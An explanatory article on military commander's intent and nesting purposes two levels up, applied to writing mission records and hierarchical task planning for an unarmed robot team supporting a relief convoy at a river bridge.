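# Nested Intent: Breaking a Commander's Purpose into Tasks for Machine Teams

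## What "intent two levels up" means and why armies teach it

Commander's intent is a short statement of a military operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants when it ends. Armies include it in their orders because plans go wrong, and a subordinate who knows a plan's purpose can often still do something useful after the plan has failed. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps teach their people the intent of both the headquarters that gave them their order and the one above it. Designers of robot teams can now use the same practice, since a robot that can change its own plan needs a way to judge what would make the new plan better.

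### Orders, tasks and purposes

An army is organized in levels, which soldiers call echelons. A company of one or two hundred soldiers belongs to a battalion, and several battalions make up a brigade. Orders pass down from each level to the one below. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), which soldiers usually cite as ADP 6-0, is the main American text on how this should work. It defines an order as a spoken, written or signalled communication that carries instructions from a superior to a subordinate. An order's standard format has five paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal), from which each subordinate unit learns its task (what it has to do) and its purpose (why).

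Suppose a relief convoy is heading to a town beyond a river, which has a bridge and, 6 km upstream, a ford. A company commander gives an unarmed machine team (several robots that share a mission and can change their own plans) the task of watching the north and south approaches to the bridge. The purpose one level up from the team is the company's, which is to have the approaches watched so that the convoy can cross by 18:00. The purpose two levels up is that of the battalion above the company, which is to get water and medicine to the town before nightfall.

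The purposes nest, meaning each serves the one above it. Watching the approaches helps the convoy cross, and the crossing helps the town. In the battalion's plan, the convoy is the main effort, the subordinate unit whose success directly achieves the higher unit's purpose. The company and its robots support it.

An end state is the set of conditions a commander wants to exist when the operation ends. Here that might be the convoy unloading in the town before dark, with the road behind it open. Commander's intent states the purpose and end state together, and the Army manual calls for a brief paragraph. According to the manual, the intent should give the broader purpose rather than repeat the "why" in the unit's mission statement. It should also relate that purpose to what the higher commander is trying to do, so a properly written intent already refers to the level above.

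Commanders are supposed to write this paragraph themselves. The manual quotes the British field marshal William Slim, who said that the intention was the only part he drafted of the dozens of operation orders he supposed had gone out in his name during the Second World War. *Commander's Intent Defined* (Ettore, 1993), an article for U.S. Marines, recommends that junior officers in a hurry start with the words "Final result desired is". One of its examples is to block an enemy north of a certain road so that a neighbouring company can move freely. Like the order to the machine team, it states a condition on the ground and then the reason someone else needs it.

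In mission command, the style of command that depends on all this, the commander states the result and the purpose and leaves the method to the subordinate. In the U.S. Army definition, it "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) summarizes it as "centralised intent and decentralised execution".

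### Two levels, read from either end

The first chapter of ADP 6-0 states the American rule on two levels three times, in slightly different forms. According to paragraph 1-23, understanding the intent two echelons up "further enhances unity of effort" and gives people throughout a formation a basis for making their own decisions. Paragraph 1-45 has each commander's intent nest within the intent two levels up. Under paragraph 1-50, soldiers two echelons down should easily remember and clearly understand the intent. In the example, the battalion commander therefore has to write a paragraph that still makes sense to the person or machine watching the bridge.

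Other American material has the same rule. The undated Army *Instructor Notes Lesson Script* tells staff officers to understand the mission and intent of their higher headquarters "and their higher headquarters" before continuing their analysis. Ettore wants every Marine to know the intent two levels up. The NATO text's passage on mission analysis has a commander look only one level up, telling him to translate "the higher commander's intent" for his own level.

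None of these passages gives a reason for choosing two levels, but Ettore's remark about succession suggests a good one. A lieutenant leads a platoon within a company. If the company commander is suddenly out of action and the lieutenant takes over, he most needs to know the battalion's intent, which was two levels above him a minute earlier. If he already knows it, he can take command without a briefing.

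A second reason to teach intent two levels up matters more for robots, which seldom have to take over command of a company. The purpose one level up includes details that only serve the purpose above it. Someone who doesn't know that higher purpose cannot tell which details are essential.

### When the bridge goes

Suppose that in mid-afternoon the river takes the bridge out.

A team that knows only its task keeps watching the approaches, because it can still do what the order said. A team that also knows the purpose one level up can see that no convoy will cross here by 18:00 or later, so it stops and reports. A team that knows the purpose two levels up has a reason to check the ford, because the town needs the water and medicine whichever way they come.

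Suppose the convoy was due at the bridge at 17:45 and can manage 15 km/h on the river track. It would reach the ford at about 18:10. That fails the company's purpose, which includes the 18:00 deadline, but it may still satisfy the battalion's, since the town asked for supplies before nightfall and the deadline was only meant to ensure that.

The example depends on the word "cross", because the order doesn't say whether the convoy has to cross the bridge or the river. A team that took it to mean the river might look for a ford even with only one level of purpose to guide it. So better drafting of the first level could provide some of what the second level provides, and human officers also misread what their commanders write.

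A subordinate can know the purpose without knowing the plan. The company may want the robots to stay where they are to keep traffic off the broken span, or another unit may already be at the ford. Under the U.S. Army manual, intent both allows subordinates to use initiative during execution and sets limits on it. Those limits depend on the operation. River crossings are among the manual's examples of work that may need tighter, more centralized control, because many units have to coordinate their actions. Even then, subordinates must use their initiative when existing orders no longer make sense.

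### From Moltke to "nesting"

The doctrine grew out of Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806 (ADP 6-0 misdates it to 1809). Reformers argued for decades over how to command large armies spread across wide battlefields, and concluded that the officer on the spot often understood the fight better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of that staff from 1857, held that no plan could be relied on much beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave the tactical detail to subordinates. He thought a commander who kept intervening took on other people's work and soon had more than he could do. The method became known as *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", and German regulations codified it in 1888.

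*Commander's Intent* (1995), a monograph by an Army officer named Patterson, traces how the idea reached America. General William T. Sherman, then head of the U.S. Army, toured Europe in 1871–72 to see how the Prussians had won their wars, and others followed up his visit. At Fort Leavenworth, the Army's school in Kansas, an instructor named Eben Swift turned German practice into American lessons. By Patterson's account, the usual technique was to take a German concept, present it as original, and illustrate it from the Civil War. The Army's first formal doctrine, the Field Service Regulations of 1905, titled the second paragraph of an order "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". Where the situation might change before an order arrived, the regulations recommended a letter of guidance instead, which should "lay stress upon the object to be attained, and leave open the means".

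ADP 6-0 still uses a Civil War example as an illustration. On 4 April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant, newly in command of all the Union armies, wrote to Sherman about the coming campaign. Grant planned to have all parts of the army work together towards something like a common centre. Sherman's part was to move against Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, break it up, and get as far as he could into the enemy's interior, damaging its war resources on the way. "I do not propose to lay down for you a plan of campaign," Grant wrote. He asked Sherman to send his own plan as early as he could.

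Sherman answered on 10 April. He repeated his two jobs in his own words and added a third, which was to keep Johnston too busy to send any of his force against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant gives no such instruction in the passages that the manual prints. Sherman worked it out from the larger plan. Because the Union armies were meant to work together, an idle Johnston was a danger to the others even if he never came near Sherman. This is a good example of a subordinate reasoning from the purpose above his own task, but it is weak evidence that the doctrine works, since it comes from a campaign that the Union won. It also covers only one level, because only the civilian government stood above Grant.

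There was disagreement from the start about how far down the chain of command to share a commander's purpose. Patterson reports that the Germans passed on the higher commander's intentions only to those who needed them, partly for secrecy and partly because they feared that officers who knew too much would be slower to follow a change of plan. Swift was stricter, writing in 1906 that no subordinate outside the commander's staff need know what the commander intended to do next. By 1930, an Army manual called for the highest commander's intentions to permeate the whole command. The two-level rule looks like a compromise between these positions, though nobody seems to have argued for it as one.

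The practice largely lapsed in Vietnam. Few engagements involved more than a company or two, and senior officers could hover over them in helicopters and direct the fight by radio. Soldiers called this the "Big Squad Leader in the Sky". Patterson concedes there is no direct evidence for why the practice lapsed, but he suggests that a commander who can be present everywhere sees little point in explaining his purpose. An operator with a good video link to a robot can be tempted to skip the explanation too, which causes trouble when the link drops.

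The revival began in 1976, when General William DePuy's new command rewrote FM 100-5, the Army's main operations manual. The 1986 edition included a definition of intent taken almost word for word from a 1982 draft by Lieutenant Colonel Huba Wass de Czege, who had drawn the idea from the German doctrine of his own day, apparently without having read Swift. The word "nesting" also dates from these years. Patterson traces it to DePuy's explanations of the doctrine and says it was not in FM 100-5, though people often credit the manual.

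He ends by complaining that by 1993 intent had become "a thing, not a concept", a paragraph that officers wrote once at the start of an operation and then referred back to. Swift had expected commanders to keep updating it during the fight, in person if possible. A mission file that an operator loads before launch and never updates has the same weakness.

### Whether the doctrine covers machines

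Machine teams raise a new question about intent because they may have to choose a new plan while nobody is watching. A remotely piloted drone does not raise it, because the pilot has read the order and knows the intent.

The U.S. Army is moving quickly towards such teams. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that an order of 1 October 2026 directs the vice chief of staff to establish a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Aviation Week's *Debrief* (2026) adds that the Army has ordered the creation of autonomous units. The written doctrine deliberately lags behind. In March, the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026) described a policy of fielding drones first and writing the manuals from what soldiers learn. Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine office, said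 that as units gain experience "we can better determine what the doctrine should say". The announcement covers a forthcoming manual on small-drone tactics, a revised one on defeating small drones, and new advice to make first contact with the enemy through sensors or unmanned systems where possible, but it doesn't cover how a commander should state intent to a machine.

When Army writers do discuss artificial intelligence and mission command together, they may give the machine a different job. An Army War College article, *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, takes ADP 6-0 as current doctrine and proposes using AI to condense battlefield information for human commanders, who still receive the intent. The foreword to the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance the vice chief of staff issued in October, likewise says technology will extend the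 Army's reach while war "remains a human contest of wills".

Anyone who writes intent for robots today is mostly borrowing from doctrine meant for people, and some of it does not carry over. ADP 6-0 bases trust on character, commitment and shared hardship. It expects shared understanding to come from common schooling and conversation, and it favors commanders giving their intent face to face so that subordinates can question it immediately. A lieutenant who hears "water and medicine before nightfall" draws on that background and knows without being told that a ford is no use if the trucks will sink in it. A machine team has this information only if its designers, its software or the order itself supplies it. ADP 6-0's rule on responsibility does carry over unchanged. Commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it, so the company commander is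 accountable if the robots leave the bridge for the ford.

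## Writing the machine team's purpose from the two higher levels

A lieutenant can read the company's order alongside the battalion's and work out for himself what his platoon is there to achieve. For a machine team, a person usually has to work this out and write it down. Army staffs already have a procedure for this, called mission analysis, and most of it works just as well for robots. The main addition is a final step in which someone turns the finished statement into a record that planning software can use.

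### Reading the two orders above

Under the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), staffs begin by studying the orders from above. They take the mission and the commander's intent from both one and two levels up. From one level up they also take much else, including the concept of operations (how the commander expects the units to work together), the timeline, the available equipment, and the missions of neighbouring and supported units. In the bridge example, the part about other units, which is easy to skim, is probably the most useful because it covers the convoy.

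Staff who find an order confusing or contradictory have to ask about it immediately. The machine team's staff may be one operator with a laptop, who can start by asking what "cross by 18:00" means. Suppose the company answers that every truck has to be over the river by then.

The staff then lists the tasks. The higher headquarters assigns specified tasks, usually in the mission and execution paragraphs of the order, though some appear in annexes or in the commander's spoken instructions. Implied tasks are not stated in the order, but the unit must do them to accomplish the mission. A specified or implied task is essential if the mission cannot succeed without it, and it then belongs in the unit's mission statement.

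The robots have two specified tasks, watching the north approach and watching the south approach. They also have three implied tasks, which take more thought to identify: getting into place before the convoy arrives, having enough battery to stay until the last truck has crossed, and telling the convoy what they see. The last of these is essential, because robots that recorded a tree falling across the road but told no one would complete both specified tasks without helping the convoy.

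The Army guide also has a category called the be-prepared mission, for work a unit might have to do because another part of the plan has succeeded or failed. Checking the ford fits this category well. A be-prepared mission can never be an essential task, which makes sense here because nobody needs to go to the ford if the plan goes well. But if the company lists the check in advance, the operator can make sure one robot keeps enough charge for a 6 km trip.

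A constraint is a restriction from a higher command that requires or forbids an action. The guide also counts physical limits as constraints, such as the number of vehicles that can cross a bridge in a given time. If ten trucks reach this bridge at 17:45 and one can cross each minute, the last will be over at 17:55. The convoy can therefore stop for up to five minutes, and the robots need that figure to judge whether a stalled car is an emergency.

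Staffs also list their assumptions, which are what they must accept as true without proof in order to plan. If a key assumption might prove false, they prepare an alternative plan. The guide warns that an unstated assumption may be more dangerous than a stated one that turns out to be wrong. The company's order assumes that the bridge will still be standing at 17:45. A human reader makes that assumption without noticing, but it is worth writing down for a machine team because software can monitor an assumption only if someone has specified it.

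### Drawing the nesting diagram

In the slide set *Its About the Mission*, Bray, a retired Army officer, describes the first step of mission analysis as establishing "horizontal and vertical nesting". A nesting diagram shows both. The planner draws a box for each unit, writes the unit's task and purpose inside, and places the higher unit above a row of its subordinates.

Vertical links join each unit's purpose to the purpose of the unit above. The planner tests a vertical link by asking whether the lower unit's success would help the higher unit achieve its purpose. Horizontal links join neighbouring units when one creates a condition that another needs. For example, in a sample mission statement from the Army guide, a brigade secures a road "to enable the movement of humanitarian assistance materials" by someone else.

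The bridge example has one box at the top, two in the row below, and one beneath the company:

| Unit | Task | Purpose | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | Bring relief supplies to the town | The town has water and medicine before nightfall | Top of the diagram |
| Convoy (battalion's main effort) | Cross the river, drive to the town and unload | The town has water and medicine before nightfall | Up to the battalion |
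| Company | Have the approaches to the bridge watched | The convoy can cross by 18:00 | Across to the convoy, and through it to the battalion |
| Machine team | Watch the north and south approaches | The convoy can cross by 18:00 | Up to the company |

The convoy's purpose rightly repeats the battalion's word for word. The other units support the convoy, which is the main effort, so the battalion achieves its purpose only if the convoy does. If the convoy's purpose were only an intermediate step, every unit could succeed and the operation could still fail. Suppose the convoy had been ordered to cross "in order to reach the far bank by 18:00". The robots could watch the road, the company could keep the convoy informed, and ten trucks could park on the far bank at 17:55 without delivering any water to the town.

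Ryan, an Army major, says in the monograph *Initiative and Intent* (1997) that the purposes a commander assigns define which unit supports which. This means that "main effort" makes sense only in relation to a particular level of command. The machine team has the same purpose as the company, so the team is the company's main effort, although the company itself only supports the convoy. Software that gives extra weight to a main effort needs a record of whose main effort it is.

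Some planners instead make each unit's purpose the *task* of the unit above. *A Methodology for Doctrine in Modeling and Simulation* (Hieb and Kearley, 2004) describes this approach in the Missions and Means Framework, which the Defense Modeling and Simulation Office developed with the U.S. Army. In one of the framework's examples, a unit blocks a road to prevent reinforcements from reaching a capital, the unit above prevents reinforcement to help isolate a rebel government, and so on up to the national interest. This chain is easy to check because each unit's purpose has to match the wording of the task above it. It works badly when the higher unit has simply handed its task down, because the lower unit's task and purpose are then the same. At the bridge, for example, the robots' task and purpose would both be to watch the approaches.

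### Writing the statement and checking it

A mission statement covers who, what, when, where and why. The Army guide describes the "what" and the "why" as the hard parts. It advises commanders to take the verb from doctrine's list of defined tasks, because those words have military meanings that differ from their dictionary meanings. For a robot, the operator also has to choose a verb that matches one of the behaviors its software supports.

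For the bridge, the statement might read: "From 16:00 the machine team watches the north and south approaches to the bridge and reports any obstruction to the convoy, so that the convoy can cross the river by 18:00."

The intent paragraph is harder to write. In *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent*, Marine captain Downes (1993) compares writing it to using a telephoto lens. Many commanders zoom in on the plan as soon as they receive a mission, then write an intent to fit that plan. Downes wants them to zoom out first. They should read both higher intents, study the wider situation and write their own intent, then check it against their mission and the two higher intents. Only then should they zoom in to the plan and the tasks for subordinates. This order matters because one big change in the situation can make the mission, plan and tasks obsolete, while the intent "remains a constant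 element in comparison".

Downes also insists that intent should describe what the commander wants to do to the enemy, without prescribing friendly actions. A relief convoy has no enemy, but the advice still works if we take it to mean that intent should describe a change outside the unit. The purpose could then be "the convoy gets across" but not "the robots maintain continuous coverage," which describes the unit's own actions.

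Dotterer's *Commander's Intent: Less is Better* offers a quicker method, based on what observers saw companies do at an Army training center. The commander completes the sentence "If we do nothing else during tomorrow's mission, we must", and the answer is more or less the intent. For the machine team, a good answer would be "let the convoy know in time whether it can cross". Dotterer attributes some of the long statements to company commanders who thought that supporting the two higher intents meant covering everything in them. He tells them to reread both intents, compare them with their own tasks, and extract the one thing that matters most. If a company's missions conflict, its commander should ask the next commander up which comes first.

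The team's intent might then read:

> The town needs water and medicine before nightfall, and the convoy carrying them has to cross the river by 18:00. We will tell the convoy in time whether the bridge and its approaches are usable. At the end, every truck is across and the road behind them is open. If the convoy cannot meet both times, reaching the town before nightfall matters more.

The operator cannot make up that last sentence, because it ranks the battalion's purpose above the company's deadline. The company has to confirm it and may need to ask the battalion.

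The final check is the back-brief, in which the subordinate explains the plan to the superior. A machine's back-brief should show how it has interpreted the order, because software can return any text it receives, so repeating the order proves very little. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a robotics thesis, argues for turning a spoken or written instruction into an explicit task specification, so that people can inspect how the robot has interpreted the requirements and which objects and places it has matched to the words. At the bridge, the operator could see on a map which stretch of road the robots have matched to "the north approach."

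The operator should then change the situation and ask for a new plan. For example, the bridge might collapse at 16:30, a truck might break down halfway over, or the radio might fail. Human units need this check too. In an experiment by Shattuck, battalion commanders accepted only 17 of 32 responses by their company commanders as matching their intent. Holder (2017) summarizes the experiment in *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory.

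### What belongs in an intent statement

The example paragraph above contains a purpose, an end state and a priority, but no method. Soldiers have argued about these elements since the U.S. Army revived the idea of commander's intent.

Ryan traces the problem to 1982, when the Army published a new FM 100-5 that used the word "intent" without describing what a statement of intent should contain. The draft had included a working definition, but it disappeared after General Donn Starry, who had been promoting the idea, left the command responsible for the manual. Commanders filled their intent statements with summaries of their plans, long guidance on weapons and a good deal of bravado. Ryan says that no edition described intent until 1993, which seems to conflict with Patterson's account of the 1986 edition.

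In May 1988 the Army's Training and Doctrine Command finally sent out a list of what a commander should state: the broad purpose, the results he expected, how those results would help later operations, and roughly how he pictured achieving them. But the Command called this the "concept of operation". Many commanders were already writing something they called an intent, so they now wrote two overlapping statements.

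The main disagreement was over whether a commander's intent statement should include the method. The 1993 FM 100-5 left it out and specified purpose and end state. The Command and General Staff College kept teaching a version with purpose, method, end state and acceptable risk, and most commanders in the field followed the college. Their method sections tended to repeat the concept of operations, which made the statements long. The 1997 staff manual therefore excluded method and risk and added key tasks, which are things the force must do, or conditions it must meet, whichever plan it uses.

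That manual nearly left out purpose as well. Some of its writers thought purpose only repeated the "why" in the mission statement. Others replied that there are two levels of purpose, one for the unit's assigned task and one for the operation as a whole. Neither side won, so the manual made the broader purpose optional. Ryan thinks the second group was right, because without the overall purpose, nothing in a statement connects local actions to the whole force. The bridge example supports him, since the "why" in the team's mission statement covers only the crossing.

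Armies still differ on what a commander's intent should include. In the 2020 Army guide, it consists of an expanded purpose, key tasks and an end state. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a study of military human-robot interaction, quotes Australian doctrine, which defines intent as the operation's "purpose, method and end state".

Method looks like the most dangerous part of an intent statement to give a machine. A lieutenant who reads "the convoy will use the bridge" takes it as the commander's picture of how the day should go, but a machine's planner may take it as a requirement and reject the ford. Some experimental evidence supports leaving method out. Holder describes a 2007 study by Winner and colleagues that compared intent statements prescribing particular courses of action with statements giving priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. Explicit priorities improved both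 shared interpretation and adaptability. The experiment dealt with people, but Holder suggests that stated priorities might also be a good way to guide a robot's choices.

Key tasks have a milder version of the same problem. Ryan points out that "task" in a mission statement means something narrow and precise, such as seizing or blocking, whereas a key task can be a condition. "At least one crossing stays usable" is a valid key task, but it isn't an action a robot can carry out, so it should be recorded as a goal in the machine's record.

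The Army guide suggests three to five sentences, but practice has been much looser. Holder reports that when Klein collected 97 intent statements in 1993, they ranged from 21 to 484 words, and many ignored the official structure. An article at Wavell Room (2021), a British military website, criticizes, half in jest, paragraphs full of effects verbs, obscure objective names and acronyms, in which the outcome and the end state are routinely the same.

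Shafley, in *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent*, blames the staffs. When he commanded a U.S. Navy destroyer squadron, he worked with his planners on carefully formatted orders but still ended up explaining them to the other commanders in plain language. He concluded that orders are for watchstanders and planners, while intent is for commanders, who should write it themselves. His model is the letter Admiral Chester Nimitz sent before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In five sentences, Nimitz told two subordinate admirals when to risk their forces. Shafley paraphrases this as an instruction to avoid attacking unless they knew they could win.

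The usual reason to keep a statement of intent short is that people have to remember it, but a computer can store 484 words as easily as 21. Nimitz could also be brief because his admirals already knew how to judge a naval battle, and a machine team lacks that background. However, a longer statement gives its author more chances to contradict himself or to include a method among the purposes, and a machine is less likely than a lieutenant to detect these errors. The sensible arrangement is probably a short paragraph for the people, with a longer record attached for the software.

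### Turning the statement into a record

The simplest way to record the commander's purpose is to keep the paragraph as written. Free text preserves everything the commander wrote, including the emphasis and the reasons. But an ordinary planner cannot test a plan against it, and two readers can interpret the same sentence differently. Language models can translate the text into more formal records, but this has its own problems, which a later section covers.

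Military engineers have wanted something stricter for decades. Battle management language (BML) is a family of formal languages for orders and reports, intended by its developers for real troops, simulated troops and eventually robots. In its basic form, an order has fields for who, what, when, where and why. Michael Hieb and Ulrich Schade gave BML a formal grammar so that software can parse an order much as it parses code. The "why" field can link one task to another. For example, the machine team watches the north approach *in order to* enable the convoy's crossing.

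BML therefore preserves the nesting diagram fairly well, if somebody fills in the "why" at every level. It loses most of what the commander would say about degree. For example, it links the watching to the crossing but doesn't show how late the crossing can be and still be useful. BML also leaves the receiver to work out how to do the task. That suits a human company or a robot that can plan, but for a simpler robot the sender has to break the action into steps the robot can execute directly.

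Per Gustavsson and his collaborators tried to put the rest of the intent paragraph into this kind of format. In his thesis, *Modelling, Formalising, and Implementing Intent in Command and Control Systems*, Gustavsson argues that the data exchange models of the time could not represent intent in a form machines could interpret. He also points out that people define intent differently, a difficulty that arises before any programming begins. People who disagree about purpose, method and key tasks therefore also disagree about which database fields to include.

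Their answer was the Operations Intent and Effects Model. In *Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism*, Gustavsson, Heib and colleagues (2009) offered it as a contribution to two standards then in development, the coalition version of BML and the Military Scenario Definition Language, which describes the starting position for a simulation. Gustavsson's slides, *BML* (2009), include an example end state set in Sweden. The harbour at Oxelösund is working and safe for friendly ships, Skavsta airport is usable, and the brigade has at least one main supply route open between them. An observer could check each condition. The supply route condition is the best written of the three because any open route satisfies it. The equivalent at the river would be "at least one crossing that a loaded truck can use".

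The two standards have since merged into C2SIM, which the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization approved in 2020. C2SIM gives command systems, simulators and robots a shared vocabulary for orders, reports and starting conditions, so a unit's name refers to the same unit in every system. This preserves the content of an order as it moves between systems, but it does not give the receiving system any judgement. A robot can receive a purpose correctly expressed in C2SIM and still plan without using it.

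Planning software generally works with goals, constraints and scores. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) represents commander's intent as a set of goals and constraints, which is about the smallest version a planner can use. A goal condition is a statement that must be true at the end, such as "the town has water and medicine before nightfall". It preserves the end state and leaves the method open, but it doesn't allow for partial success, so delivering nine truckloads out of ten counts as a failure, just as delivering none does.

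A hard constraint is a condition that no acceptable plan may break. Hard constraints suit safety limits, such as a rule that no truck may enter the ford until a robot has measured the depth, because the planner can't break the rule however much more water that would bring to the town. They suit deadlines less well. If the company's 18:00 deadline becomes a hard constraint and the bridge collapses, the planner will report that no plan exists, although the trucks could still reach the town before dark.

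Weighted utilities solve that problem by giving each outcome a score, which preserves degrees of success and the commander's priorities. The danger lies in the numbers. Suppose a planner scores each plan as

$$U = 100a - wm,$$

where *a* is the share of the supplies that reaches the town before nightfall, *m* is the number of minutes after 18:00 at which the last truck gets across, and *w* is the penalty for each late minute. If the convoy never crosses, *m* is zero. After the bridge collapses, the first truck can be at the ford by 18:10. If the ford also takes one truck a minute, the last is over at 18:20, so *a* = 1, *m* = 20 and the plan scores 100 − 20*w*. Giving up scores zero. The ford therefore wins only if *w* is less than 5. A company that cares a lot about punctuality might well choose 6, and the planner would then prefer a town with no water to a convoy that is twenty minutes late.

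The Army guide's advice on comparing plans helps a little here. Each criterion should have a definition, a unit of measure, a benchmark and a rule for whether more or less is better. The weights should reflect the judgement of the decision-maker, who can start with words (equal, slightly favored, strongly favored) and convert them into numbers later. Following this advice would not have revealed the mistake above, which was to score the company's deadline as if it were valuable in itself. The mistake is visible in the nesting diagram, which shows that the deadline serves the delivery.

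A reasonable record for the bridge uses several of these forms together and keeps the original paragraph with them:

- **P2, battalion's purpose (goal):** the town has water and medicine before nightfall. The battalion supplies a clock time for "nightfall".
- **P1, company's purpose (goal, with a small penalty for lateness):** every truck is across the river by 18:00, *in order to* achieve P2.
- **T1, team's task:** watch the north approach from 16:00 until the last truck is over, *in order to* achieve P1.
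- **T2, team's task:** watch the south approach for the same period, *in order to* achieve P1.
- **T3, implied task:** tell the convoy and the company about any obstruction likely to last more than five minutes, *in order to* achieve P1 and P2.
- **B1, be-prepared task:** on the company's order, measure the depth and check the riverbed at the ford, *in order to* achieve P2.
- **A1, assumption:** the bridge can carry a loaded truck. T1 and T2 depend on it.
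- **C1, hard constraint:** no truck enters the ford until B1 shows that it is safe.
- **Text:** the intent paragraph, word for word.

When the bridge collapses, A1 becomes false and the software can follow the links. T1 and T2 no longer help anyone cross, so the team needs new work. T3 still applies, because the convoy has to know about the collapse. B1 leads directly to P2, which the convoy can still achieve, so the team has good reason to ask the company for permission to go to the ford.

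These links are only claims by the person who wrote the record, and a small error in one can do a lot of damage. If the operator had linked B1 to P1 instead of P2, the record would have shown the ford only as a way to meet the 18:00 deadline. Once the software had calculated that the trucks would be late, it would have had no recorded reason to send a robot there.

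## Breaking the purpose into tasks with a hierarchical planner

The record for the bridge lists what the team has to do and why, but a robot can't execute an entry such as "watch the north approach" until software turns it into movements, camera commands and radio messages. The classic software for this is a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner, which replaces large tasks with smaller ones until only actions that a robot can perform remain. An HTN planner seems well suited to nested intent because a staff breaks a mission into tasks for its units in much the same way, but the standard version keeps the tasks and drops the reasons for them.

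### The parts of a planning problem

*Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) describes the parts of the world model that an HTN planner uses. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment, such as "the drone is at the company's post". Any fact not on the list counts as false.

A primitive task, or action, is something a robot can do directly. It has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it starts, and effects, which are the facts it changes. If a robot performs action *a* in state *s*, the new state is

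$$s' = (s \setminus \text{eff}^-(a)) \cup \text{eff}^+(a),$$

where eff⁻(*a*) contains the facts that the action makes false and eff⁺(*a*) the facts that it makes true.

A robot cannot execute a compound task, such as covering an approach, in one step. A method breaks one compound task into a list of subtasks, which can be primitive or compound, and has its own preconditions. The same task can have several methods. A task network is a set of tasks plus constraints on them, most often on their order, such as "reach the approach before switching on the camera".

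The planner receives the actions, the methods, an initial state and an initial task network. People usually write the methods, which contain most of the system's expert knowledge. This kind of planning dates from NOAH, a 1975 planner. SHOP, the Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner, made it popular from the late 1990s.

### Planning the watch on the bridge

Suppose the machine team has a drone, a wheeled robot, and a third robot that stays at the company's post with a full battery in case the company wants the ford checked. The operator has written three methods:

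| Method | Compound task | Preconditions | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Watch both approaches | None | Cover the north approach; cover the south approach; open a radio link to the convoy |
| M2 | Cover an approach | The wheeled robot is free | Drive it to the approach; start watching |
| M3 | Cover an approach | The drone is free | Fly it to the approach; start watching |

Driving, flying, starting to watch and opening the link are actions. A robot that has gone to one approach is no longer free for the other. A robot needs a view of the road to start watching it, and trees hide the south road from the air.

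The simplest planners take tasks in the order in which the robots will perform them, a procedure that *HyperTensioN and Total-order Forward Decomposition optimizations* (2022) describes:

1. Take the first task on the list. If the list is empty, return the plan.
2. If the task is an action and its preconditions hold, add it to the plan, update the state and go back to step 1. If they do not hold, go to step 4.
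3. If the task is compound, find the methods for it whose preconditions hold. Choose one, put its subtasks at the front of the list in place of the task, and go back to step 1. If there are none, go to step 4.
4. Backtrack. Return to the latest choice that still has an untried method, restore the list, plan and state as they were then, and try that method. If no such choice remains, report failure.

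For the bridge, M1 first replaces "watch both approaches" with its three subtasks. Two methods can cover the north approach, and the planner chooses M2 because it comes first. M2 works because the wheeled robot can drive north and start watching.

The planner reaches the south approach. M2 no longer applies, since the wheeled robot is busy. M3 applies, and the drone can fly there, but it cannot start watching because of the trees. With no method left for the south, the planner goes back to its choice for the north, deletes everything it has added since, and tries M3 there. Now the drone covers the north and the wheeled robot is free for the south. The finished plan has five actions: fly the drone north, start watching, drive the wheeled robot south, start watching, and open the link. The planner does all this in the model, before any robot moves.

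Sending the wheeled robot north was a good way to cover the north approach, and it caused trouble only for the next task. Human staffs make the same mistake when they give their best unit to the first task on the list. A later section covers how to divide tasks among machines.

M1 also puts the north before the south unnecessarily. Planners that accept partially ordered networks can leave the order open, so that both robots set out at once. But if the method imposes an order, the planner has to respect it. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026), which deals with loosening finished plans, treats ordering constraints from methods as mandatory.

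### A valid plan for a useless task

If the bridge collapses just before the robots set out, the operator enters this in the state and runs the planner again. It returns the same five actions, because none of them depends on the bridge. The robots still go to watch the two roads, even though the bridge they lead to is gone.

This plan is valid by the standard definition. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) defines a solution as any sequence of actions that can run from the initial state and that the planner can obtain by decomposing the initial task. Parimi (2021), in *T-HTN*, describes the problem as accomplishing tasks "rather than a pre-specified goal". The operator who wrote M1 knew that watching the road helps the convoy, but M1 has no place to record it. Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues (2012), in *A Hierarchical Goal-Based Formalism and Algorithm for Single-Agent Planning*,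 note that the meaning of a task in SHOP "depends entirely on what methods match it". If the operator renamed the top task "save the town", the planner would produce the same five actions.

The operator could add "the bridge is standing" to M1's preconditions. The planner would then report failure after the collapse, which is better than producing a useless plan but wouldn't send anyone to the ford. The operator would have to write another method for that, and one more for every other mishap they can think of, which is a lot of work. Bernd Gil, Nunes Rodrigues and colleagues (2023), in *Mission specification and decomposition for multi-robot systems*, quote a practitioner's estimate that a robot application might take two weeks to set up, with two days for the task and eight for the failure cases.

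Another remedy is to add a goal condition, as the bridge record does. HDDL, a common language for describing hierarchical planning problems, allows this, although *HDDL* (2019) treats it as optional. *HyperTensioN and Total-order Forward Decomposition optimizations* gives two ways to enforce such a goal. Software can check the goal after planning, or the person writing the planning problem can add a last action that has the goal as its precondition and no effects.

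At the bridge, the goal would be "the town has water and medicine". But this goal also rules out the original plan, because none of the robots' actions delivers water. The model has to include the convoy as well, with one action for crossing the river and another for driving to the town. Watched approaches then become a precondition for the crossing, which explains why the robots are watching. The model for any team in a supporting role likewise has to include the actions it supports, since the team's purpose is to make someone else's action possible.

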